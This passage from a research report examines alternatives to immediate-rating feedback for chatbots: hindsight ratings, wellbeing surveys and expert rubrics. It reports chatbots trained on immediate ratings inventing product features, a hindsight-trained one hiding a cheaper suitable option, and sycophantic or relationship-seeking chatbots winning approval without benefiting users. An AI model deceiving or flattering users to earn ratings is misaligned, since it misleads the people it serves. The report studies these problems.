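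*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbots trained on immediate ratings did this largely by making things up. Before training, one of these chatbots told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted in 21% of cases where the listing didn't mention it and 12% of cases where the listing ruled it out. After training, the figures were 85% and 68%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts had not worsened to the same extent. It could still largely identify the truth, but what it told customers no longer depended on it.

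Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to see whether real shoppers would react as the simulated ones had. Each took one of ten shopping scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight. They could ask about the required feature or the price, and then bought something or left. They rated the service, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

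| Measure | Immediate ratings (RLHF) | Hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test on them would have given a developer no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Among people who used the first chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Customers would have done better to ignore that chatbot and buy nothing, which would have scored 0.

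The researchers then gave the shopping chatbots general tests, with no further training. On TrustLLM, a collection of tests of trustworthiness, average accuracy on tasks that tempt a model to make things up was 44% for the original model, 43% after ordinary RLHF and 50% after RLHS. Sycophancy, which TrustLLM measures by how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after RLHF and 66.7% after RLHS. The improvement of 1.8 percentage points over the original is too small to rely on. It is also unsurprising, because the chatbots had been overpraising the products rather than the customers, and training them not to invent product features may do little to stop them from flattering users.

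### What a television leaves out

The true utility results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims and that revealing the facts can remove the reward. However, they came from an unusually favourable case. Each customer had one requirement, the product either met it or did not, and the answer appeared within minutes. Nobody had to use the television afterwards, and the typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes.

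For most advice, the outcome shows much less clearly whether the advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes several ways feedback from the world can fail. Feedback comes late for financial, dietary and career advice. Job applications and business decisions depend on so many things that a failure may have little to do with the assistant. Many interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer. The hot-sauce seller's case has the first two problems. He will know his sales by August, but a wet summer or a new competitor could have ruined a sensible plan.

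He will also never find out what would have happened if he had asked for the four-day week. This matters because a chatbot can earn a good hindsight rating by hiding the better alternative. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of "partial hindsight", in which the customer learns only about the product they bought. In their "oracle" version, the customer sees the facts about all the products. A shop could publish those facts, but nobody can tell a person how the life choices they didn't make would have turned out.

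The raters in training were simulated too. To check them, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios and compared the majority's preferred shop with the simulated customer's. The preferred shops matched in all ten scenarios, and the purchases matched 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten could occur even if the true rate of agreement were only about 80%. Agreement about which shop served a customer better is also weak evidence that simulated raters would agree with people about whether a friend was right to end a marriage.

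Simulated outcomes can also be wrong. Keeping the conversation out of the world model stops the chatbot from influencing the world model's predictions, at least when the outcome is an external fact rather than a state of mind, but it doesn't make them correct. If the world model overestimates how often small food businesses survive, training will favour telling people to start them. In the shopping experiments, a chatbot still reached a true utility of 0.12 when its own, less capable model served as the world model. But those outcomes were easy to predict, because facts such as whether a television has 8K were already written down.

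A developer who builds a world model for harder questions would also need to train it carefully. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a language model that estimated the possible results of a push. Its hazard estimates were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the same formula that underlies most reward models, moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that could not occur. Training on actual outcomes instead kept that amount at or below 1.4 points. Chatbots have usually had a lot of preference training, so a developer shouldn't assume that one can accurately predict the results of its own advice.

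### Whose verdict counts

Preferring the August verdict to the Friday one also means siding with one of the seller's conflicting preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such conflicts. Its example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will not refill it. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will assume the guest wants more and refill it.

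In their model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the impulsive part wants another with probability p, and if it does, the person carries on without thinking. The reflective part remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and the time spent on it could have been worth W elsewhere. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing, but the person can't leave until the impulsive part lets go. If the visit is worth making at all, the averages are:

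Value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Length of a visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0, a visit lasts two items and is worth 4. Raising q to 0.8, with content that holds the person's considered interest, would lengthen the visit to five items and make it worth 10. Raising p to 0.75 instead, with content that is merely hard to put down, would also lengthen it to five items but make it worth 1. The platform would see five items in both cases. If it pushed p above 0.8, the value would turn negative and the person would stop coming, after a long period in which every measure of engagement had improved.

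Surveys can distinguish these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the last example, the answer would be two items rather than five, and the difference reflects p. Because surveys produce far less data than clicks, they would use the answers mainly to find out when engagement can be trusted. They also warn against minimising regret alone, since a person who never visits has none. The same warning applies to advice, because a chatbot could keep regret low by talking users out of every purchase, move and marriage.

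The model concerns feeds, but giving a flattering reply a thumbs-up seems similarly impulsive, like reaching for another potato chip. However, the model rests on the unproven assumption that the reflective part's preferences are the person's real ones. Waiting also doesn't ensure that the reflective part will answer, because people can tap through a survey months later as thoughtlessly as they first clicked.

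Using a chatbot for longer doesn't replace seeing how its advice turned out. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. They tested sycophantic, challenging and neutral versions; the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had lacked a neutral one. Participants consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful, and increasingly felt that it understood them. They gave these ratings at the end of each session, so they weren't looking back on advice they had already tried. The results still suggest that people don't tire of flattery within three weeks, and that a survey about the chatbot in general would be a poor replacement for one about how its advice turned out.

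### How later judgments go wrong

A person who looks back has more information but also has to rely on memory. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted, a pattern called the peak-end rule. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published in 1993, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total.

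If people remember chats in the same way, their ratings of how helpful a conversation was will partly reflect how it ended. A chatbot could score well by ending warmly, whatever it had said before. Showing people the original exchange would help, as would asking about results before asking for a rating.

People also defend what they have done. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. The women now rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that part of this shift is a statistical artefact, because a choice also reveals preferences that the first rating had measured imprecisely. Later experiments that removed the artefact still found an effect.

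The shoppers in the *RLHS* study had little reason to defend their choices, since the purchase was imaginary and a stranger had set their requirement. The hot-sauce seller will have given up a salary and told his friends why. In August, with sales flat, he may still say that leaving was the best thing he ever did and that the chatbot was right to back him. The bigger and less reversible the step, the more reason he has to think so. Training on hindsight ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for urging people to take drastic steps that are hard to reverse, which is nearly the opposite of the ratings' purpose.

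Luck also distorts later judgments. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same medical decision as worse when they learn the patient died. Suppose good advice succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 40%. A rater compares one user who got the good advice with one who got the bad, and prefers the advice given to whichever user did better. The rater will prefer the good advice in 36% of comparisons and the bad advice in 16%, with the rest tied, so nearly a third of the decided comparisons would favour the bad advice. Enough data would average this out, but hindsight ratings are likely to be scarce. Self-justification is harder to correct, because it pushes many people's answers in the same direction and more data would not remove it.

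### People who rated twice

Very few researchers have asked real chatbot users to judge a response again once they knew the outcome. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a developer training a chatbot on ratings that users gave after acting on its advice.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which is small. It used a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. The extension then checks for an email on the same topic with enough words in common, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a trip. When one appears, it shows the person the old conversation and requests new ratings. This is a neat way to decide when to ask again, although an email is only a hint that something has happened.

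In a two-week study, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. The average fall was 0.38 points (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities, and if these were independent, at least one would look this significant by chance about 21% of the time. Most of the captured conversations were about homework. Because no comparison group rated the conversations again without a triggering email, the study can't show how much of the fall came from seeing results.

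The interviews are more informative. One participant, fully confident in ChatGPT's answer, told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. A rating given immediately after the chat could not have reflected that error. Another participant raised two ratings after reading several papers on the subject, so later judgments are not always harsher. A third said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how affirming the chatbot was. This is awkward for developers because people who answer surveys may become harder to flatter than other users.

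Follow-up is possible on a much larger scale. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and followed up two to three weeks later. About 95% came back, though they were volunteers from a research panel, and ordinary users would be much harder to reach. Among those who had discussed their health, careers or relationships, 76% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 60% of a comparison group who had only talked about hobbies, which suggests that much of the advice was easy to follow. A follow-up like this could easily include a hindsight rating, as long as it also asked what the person had done.

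*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI trained Ash, a mental health chatbot, on what users did later, though not on what they thought of the advice. The team trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including whether people would report having acted on something and whether they would return within days. They then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of these predictions, and retention rose in a live test. A user's report of having acted is later evidence, but it doesn't show whether the action was wise. Return visits have the same weakness as they had at OpenAI. In simulated conversations, selecting replies only for user agreement achieved 95% of the full mix's gain in predicted retention.

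Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer a chatbot mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing, with optional follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers had validated them. This order makes sense because little is known about such ratings. They accept that the answers may be sparse and biased. Some of the bias would arise because users who have left can't be asked. If the owner of the hot-sauce business deletes the app after the business fails, he won't receive the August survey.

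## Reported wellbeing as a signal

Unlike a hindsight rating, in which people judge a chatbot's advice, a wellbeing questionnaire has them report how they are without mentioning the chatbot. The hot-sauce seller may defend his resignation when asked whether it was a good idea, but he has less reason to do so when asked how often he feels left out. Reported wellbeing could therefore avoid some of the self-justification that distorts hindsight ratings. However, his answers will also depend on his sales, sleep and marriage. A chatbot he uses for ten minutes a day probably affects those answers only slightly, and a developer has to separate that effect from all the others.

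### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists measure several kinds of wellbeing separately. Companies usually ask about satisfaction with a product, which is not one of them.

| What people report | Common questionnaire | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with a product | Net Promoter Score, or the company's own question | How likely they are to recommend the product, from 0 to 10 |
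| Momentary mood | Affect Grid | How pleasant and how energetic they feel now, marked on a square grid |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about their life as a whole |
| Flourishing | PERMA Profiler | 23 questions, mostly on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel, for example, left out or short of companionship |
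| Recent emotional health | WHO-5 | How often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in things |

A pleasant chat can lift someone's mood within minutes, but it should hardly change how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. Mood reported at the end of a conversation is therefore close to an immediate rating, and flattery raises it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than after talking with the neutral one.

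How people feel can also differ from how well they are doing. Anderson and colleagues mention the athlete who is in discomfort but proud of a personal record, and the smoker who enjoys a cigarette but despises the habit. They define wellbeing broadly, as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period, without committing to one philosophical account of it. A developer has to commit to one when choosing a questionnaire. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives by their own standards, while the PERMA Profiler is based on the assumption that relationships, meaning and accomplishment matter to everyone. If the sauce business gave its owner a sense of purpose while it emptied his bank account, his PERMA score might well rise, since the questionnaire has no questions about money.

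### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode for relationships, habits, hard decisions and similar matters. They would not change how chatbots learn to summarise documents or write code, where a user can judge the result at once. They organise the mode's design around three questions that they think are settled by default in current training: when, who and how.

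"When" is the period over which the developer measures success. At present a reply succeeds if the user likes it at the end of the turn. In the wellbeing mode, the developer would measure later outcomes, such as regret, clarity and progress towards a person's goals, across a whole series of conversations. Suppose someone keeps asking what a romantic interest's silence means, and the chatbot keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is comforting and may be true, but after several weeks the reassurance may have delayed an honest look at the relationship, which ratings of single replies would not show.

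The "who" question is whose interests count. Current training is based on the satisfaction of the person typing. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints to protect other people and shared facts, and would check whether the chatbot affirms some groups of users while challenging others.

The "how" is the chatbot's role, which users could choose: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to give a reason when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. This is also part of the paper's answer to the charge of paternalism.

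Wellbeing questionnaires are mainly useful for measuring how a chatbot affects its users over time. They don't capture its effects on other people, because only users fill them in. A man who stops speaking to his sister on a chatbot's advice may report less stress, but the questionnaire won't show how she was affected. A developer also can't learn much about a coaching mode by comparing users who chose it with users who didn't, because those who chose it may have been more ambitious or in more trouble to begin with. The developer would have to recruit people who want the mode and randomly assign them different versions.

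The paper suggests using the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler to evaluate groups of people in studies, not to score single replies. For training, it outlines a range of other signals at different costs. Even for evaluation, a questionnaire is useful only if average answers differ between two versions of a chatbot when one is better for people than the other.

### What platforms found when they asked about wellbeing

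Social platforms have run user-level surveys for years, asking about a person's overall experience or life rather than a particular post. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as conversations between friends. It kept some users on the old ranking for six months and surveyed 100,000 people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company found no difference in general wellbeing between the two groups. The number of people who gave the highest rating for satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

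Instagram found something similar when it hid like counts on posts. Reports of unfavourable comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that even large ranking changes usually move broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Most of the published experiments behind that figure measured political attitudes, so it is only a rough guide to wellbeing. Scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale run from 5 to 35, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so a change of 0.05 standard deviations is about a third of a point. The average would change by that much if one person in three moved up one step on the seven-step scale for one of the five statements.

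More recent evidence fits this pattern. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five alternative rankings, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political camps, and found no effect on wellbeing. However, participants' answers to a set of four narrower questions about their experiences on the platforms in the previous two weeks changed by 0.038 standard deviations.

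That change was for the worse, and most of it came from two rankings, one that added news from reliable outlets and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking with added news also made people less hostile towards the other party, even though it made the feed slightly less pleasant to use. A chatbot that disagrees with people more often could have a similar effect, and a developer who relied on questions about recent experience with the product might reject it for that reason.

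Workshop participants from the platforms had learned from such results that "a narrow scope works", as one of them put it. A platform can reduce how often strangers contact teenagers and confirm the reduction with surveys, but it will struggle to show that teenagers are happier. According to Facebook's internal documents, even answers to its questions about how users feel towards the company are often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

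This evidence doesn't prove that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues warn against that conclusion, partly because an experiment that changes one person's feed doesn't change the rest of the network. An average can also hide a concentrated effect, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Still, a study that Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran with Meta in 2020 provides a useful upper benchmark. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who gave it up for one week. If removing the product does so little, adjusting its ranking will probably do less. Chatbots might have larger effects because they respond to one person's own problems, but a developer shouldn't assume they will.

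### How many people a developer would have to ask

The smaller the difference between two versions, the more answers a developer needs to detect it. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

Answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the versions, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions do not differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d (80% power). If d is 0.05, each group needs about 6,300 answers. If 5% of people reply, that requires about 125,000 invitations per group, or 250,000 to compare two versions.

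| True difference (standard deviations) | Answers per group | Invitations per group if 5% reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 3,500 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 785,000 |

The largest companies have enough users to detect small differences in reported wellbeing. In April 2025, OpenAI could have compared two versions of ChatGPT by sending a survey to one in every 2,000 weekly users. A company with 100,000 users could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05 even if it sent the survey to all of them.

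Surveying the same people before and after they use a new version makes the comparison more precise, because much of the variation between people stays the same from month to month. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, the number of respondents needed per group falls by 64%, from 6,280 to about 2,260. But each respondent has to answer twice. If half of those who answer the first survey also answer the second, only 2.5% of the people invited will complete both, and the developer still has to invite about 90,000 people per group.

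The comparison can also be distorted when people stop using the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people use it, and 800 rate their lives at 7 out of 10 while 200 rate theirs at 4. The average is 6.4. A new version then annoys half of the unhappy people into leaving. The average among the remaining 900 rises to 6.7, although nobody's life has improved. To avoid this, a developer has to survey everyone it assigned to each version, including people who have since stopped using it. However, the unhappy people who left may be the least likely to reply.

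A wellbeing test is also slow. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so it could have fitted in a month-long trial if it had been willing to hold back a finished version for that long. It could not have run a trial for every small change to the training process.

### Liked more, but no better off

Several trials have measured people's wellbeing after they used different versions of a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between wellbeing and immediate liking. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this by adding a steering vector, which is a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Adding the vector made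 the chatbot warm, chatty and inclined to claim its own feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions. Participants talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional and personal matters or political issues. They rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. Before and after the four weeks, they also filled in questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing.

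On average, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the distant ones, but not more helpful. Mood was also slightly better after conversations with the relationship-seeking versions, by 2.5 points. Yet at the end of the month the two groups did not differ in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and did not clearly differ in social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that an effect much larger than the 0.05 typical of platforms is unlikely, at least for chats of this length over this period.

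Immediate liking therefore rose while later wellbeing stayed level instead of falling. Suppose a developer used a reward that gave a weight of 0.9 to wellbeing and 0.1 to immediate ratings. If a warm and a distant version produced the same wellbeing, the wellbeing score could not offset the ratings' bias towards warmth, and training would still make the chatbot warmer despite the ratings' small weight. Wellbeing data can show a developer that the extra likeability brought no measurable benefit, but the developer would then have to reduce the weight on likeability.

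In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions led by 11 points on how engaging people found them. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the distant ones. A developer could therefore remove more than half of this bias, which the wellbeing questionnaires could not correct, by asking the same question after a month of use. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues did not tire of flattery in three weeks, so this result may apply to a chatbot's claims of friendship but not to its tendency to agree with users.

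People came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but they did not become less attached to them. They reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their intention to seek companionship from AI in future was about 6 points stronger. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that judged its chatbot by retention would count that person as a success. Using wellbeing scores would at least avoid that mistake, which is an argument for checking them before treating return visits as evidence of benefit.

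Narrower questions again revealed more than broad ones. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 participants, the sycophantic and neutral chatbots did not differ in their effects on general emotional wellbeing. But users of the sycophantic one were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, so the change seems to have been in how they felt about that time. The researchers had listed the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, and they had chosen conversation topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship. This is still the best example of a wellbeing measure moving in the opposite direction to immediate ratings, since the same people found the sycophantic conversations more helpful.

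When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. A company that let users choose a personality and counted their choices would see no sign of the downside.

### When a useful conversation lowers the mood

Luettgau and colleagues also tracked wellbeing in their trial, in which most people followed advice GPT-4o had given them in a single 20-minute chat. They combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and satisfaction into one score and measured it before the chat, right after it, and two to three weeks later.

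Right after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems scored 0.09 lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The immediate and later results differed in the opposite direction from those in the trial of warm and distant chatbots. Talking about a difficult subject made people feel worse for a while but had no lasting effect. A chatbot trained to maximise mood at the end of a conversation could therefore learn to steer people away from their problems, for example by changing the subject from a worrying medical test to gardening.

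People's views of whether the advice had helped were also misleading. At the follow-up, those who had followed the chatbot's advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better. Their wellbeing had also improved more than that of people who ignored the advice. But both patterns were just as strong among people who had received tips about their hobbies. Most likely, people already inclined to make changes both followed advice and felt better. A developer who surveyed only those who took its chatbot's advice would have mistaken these patterns for a benefit of personal advice.

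In one comparison, wellbeing did differ between two versions of the chatbot. Half of the people who discussed personal problems had a version that could see their demographic details and earlier answers, and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than that of the other half. This is about the smallest difference that a trial of this size could be expected to detect, and detecting it depended partly on measuring everyone beforehand. The result is also fragile. Kirk and colleagues varied whether their chatbot remembered previous conversations, a similar kind of personalisation, and found no effect on wellbeing after a month.

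The trial had two other limits. Each participant had only one conversation, which gave the chatbot little chance to change anyone's life, for better or worse. A second model also checked each reply for harmful advice and replaced the reply if necessary, a safeguard that ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have. The trial does show that many people can act on a chatbot's advice without any gain that ten questionnaires could detect.

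### Time spent and loneliness

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have run a wellbeing trial of OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned people at random to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or free conversation. They measured loneliness with an eight-question scale, along with time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

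Given the same amount of daily use, people who used either chatbot voice were slightly less lonely at the end of the study than people who typed, with regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03. The advantage disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot.

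The researchers did not report how much people liked each version, so the trial does not directly test whether liking and wellbeing diverged. The closest substitute is time spent. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so the version they used longer was also, if anything, better for loneliness. Within the groups, however, the people who spent the most time were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent. The researchers did not assign participants to heavy or light use, so this may only mean that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The comparison between versions is also weakened because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the versions themselves affected. Adjusting for something that a treatment changes can distort the estimate of its effect.

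Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but everyone had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots caused the fall. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain it. Taking part in a study may also reduce loneliness. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell among people who talked daily with a companion chatbot, but it also fell in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. A company that regularly surveyed its users about loneliness without a comparison group could credit its chatbot with a benefit that came from the survey.

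Averages may also miss the people who matter most. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, which summarises this trial and a parallel analysis of ChatGPT conversations, reports that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare and concentrated in a small group, and warns that effects on this group may disappear in figures for the whole platform. If 2% of users became half a standard deviation lonelier and nobody else changed, the overall average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, and a developer would need about 157,000 answers per group to detect the change. Surveying heavy users separately would work better.

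In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

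People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, without working noticeably more or less. Some said they had asked a relative for a recipe or brainstormed with a colleague when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. However, neither their emotional state nor their scores on a broader wellbeing questionnaire changed significantly, so the effect again appeared in a narrower measure than general wellbeing.

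Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants how much they liked the assistant's replies, so they can't show directly that liking and wellbeing diverged. But the participants had all been using ChatGPT by choice for at least 15 minutes a day, and many presumably found it useful. If the result is right, a chatbot can satisfy people with every answer and still leave them a little lonelier, because each good answer removes a reason to ask someone else. Neither immediate ratings nor later ratings of the advice would reveal this. A chatbot rewarded for reducing loneliness might learn to suggest asking a colleague, which would help some users and irritate those who just wanted an answer.

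There are several reasons for caution. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, and significant results from trials that are too small tend to overstate the effect. More of the two-week group finished the final survey (86%, against 74% of the one-day group), although a reanalysis that corrected for this gave similar results. Participants also knew what they had given up and could guess what the researchers expected. At the later follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not significant. The loneliness results rely on the same kind of self-report. The experiment also compared having an assistant with having none, so it does not show whether a better-designed assistant would avoid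 the negative effect.

### The privacy objection

A loneliness or depression score is much more sensitive personal information than a thumbs-up. Anderson and colleagues consider the objections that follow-up surveys are too noisy and intrusive to use, and that a company rewarded for measuring its users' lives might start to watch them. They concede this danger but reply that developers should survey only people who have consented and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement and retention, without anyone checking the results.

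Using the answers for evaluation before training, as they advise, protects privacy as well as accuracy. To compare two versions, a developer needs to know which version each person used and what score they reported, but not what they said to the chatbot. Training on the answers would usually require linking each person's score to their conversations, so that the training process could determine which replies to make more likely.

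Research that needs users' conversations can limit who sees them. In its analysis alongside the MIT trial, OpenAI used automated classifiers to label nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for signs of emotional engagement. No person read the interactions, and the system kept the labels but not the text. Some users will still object to a program searching their messages for signs of affection or distress, which is a good reason to ask for their consent first.

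People who agree to answer questions about their lives may differ from those who refuse. If the developer assigns chatbot versions at random after people have agreed, the comparison between versions is fair for this group, but the result may not hold for everyone else. The most vulnerable users might be the least willing to take part.

Asking users about their wellbeing also creates a responsibility toward those who report getting worse. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6–8% of people in every group worsened enough on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety to move into the range that suggests a clinical problem. There is no sign that the chatbot caused this, and the researchers gave all participants information about mental health support. At the same rate, a developer that collected the 12,600 answers needed to compare two versions would find about 750 to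 1,000 people whose mental health had recently deteriorated. Collecting answers anonymously would protect these people's privacy but prevent the company from offering them help.

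## Expert judgment as a signal

A psychologist can read a few dozen of a chatbot's conversations in an afternoon and say which replies look harmful, whereas learning whether a new version makes people lonelier may take thousands of questionnaires and a month. Expert judgment is almost as quick to collect as a thumbs-up and, like a thumbs-up, applies to a particular reply or conversation, so a developer can train on it directly. But the expert is predicting how a reply will affect someone, and may be wrong.

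### From an opinion to a score

Specialists can't read millions of replies, so developers mostly ask them to write rules and check how a model applies them. The specialists describe good and bad behaviour in a certain kind of conversation, such as one with someone who may be suicidal. They turn these descriptions into criteria that a reader could check against a transcript, and grade a sample of conversations by hand. The developer then gives the criteria to a language model, known as the judge, and compares its grades with the specialists'. If they are close enough, the judge scores the remaining conversations.

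The details of this procedure affect the scores. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental health conversations, clinicians marked whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot met, partly met or missed it. The researchers also tried four ways of prompting the judge on eight conversations, and chose to score one criterion at a time because this produced clear majority decisions more often.

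Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, for the fifth evening in a row, whether her boyfriend's short texts mean he is losing interest. In reply A, the chatbot tells her that he is obviously just tired from work, he loves her and she should stop worrying. In reply B, it expresses sympathy, says it can't tell what he feels from a text, mentions that she has asked the same thing all week, and suggests that she talk to him on Saturday.

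Anderson and colleagues propose three markers that would suit this case: whether a reply helps the user live with ambiguity, invites her to consider another perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. With 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met and 0 for missed, a judge might score the replies like this:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves open what she cannot yet know | 0 | 1 |
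| Invites her to consider another perspective | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comforts her without confirming an unsupported belief | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.83 |

She might well prefer reply A. If a reward model trained on immediate ratings scored A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, the developer would have to put at least 31% of the total weight on the expert score for training to favour B.

The judge also needs to see the conversations from the previous four evenings, since reply A might be harmless on a single bad night. Anderson and colleagues add that researchers would still have to check such markers against outcomes that matter.

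### Clinicians at OpenAI

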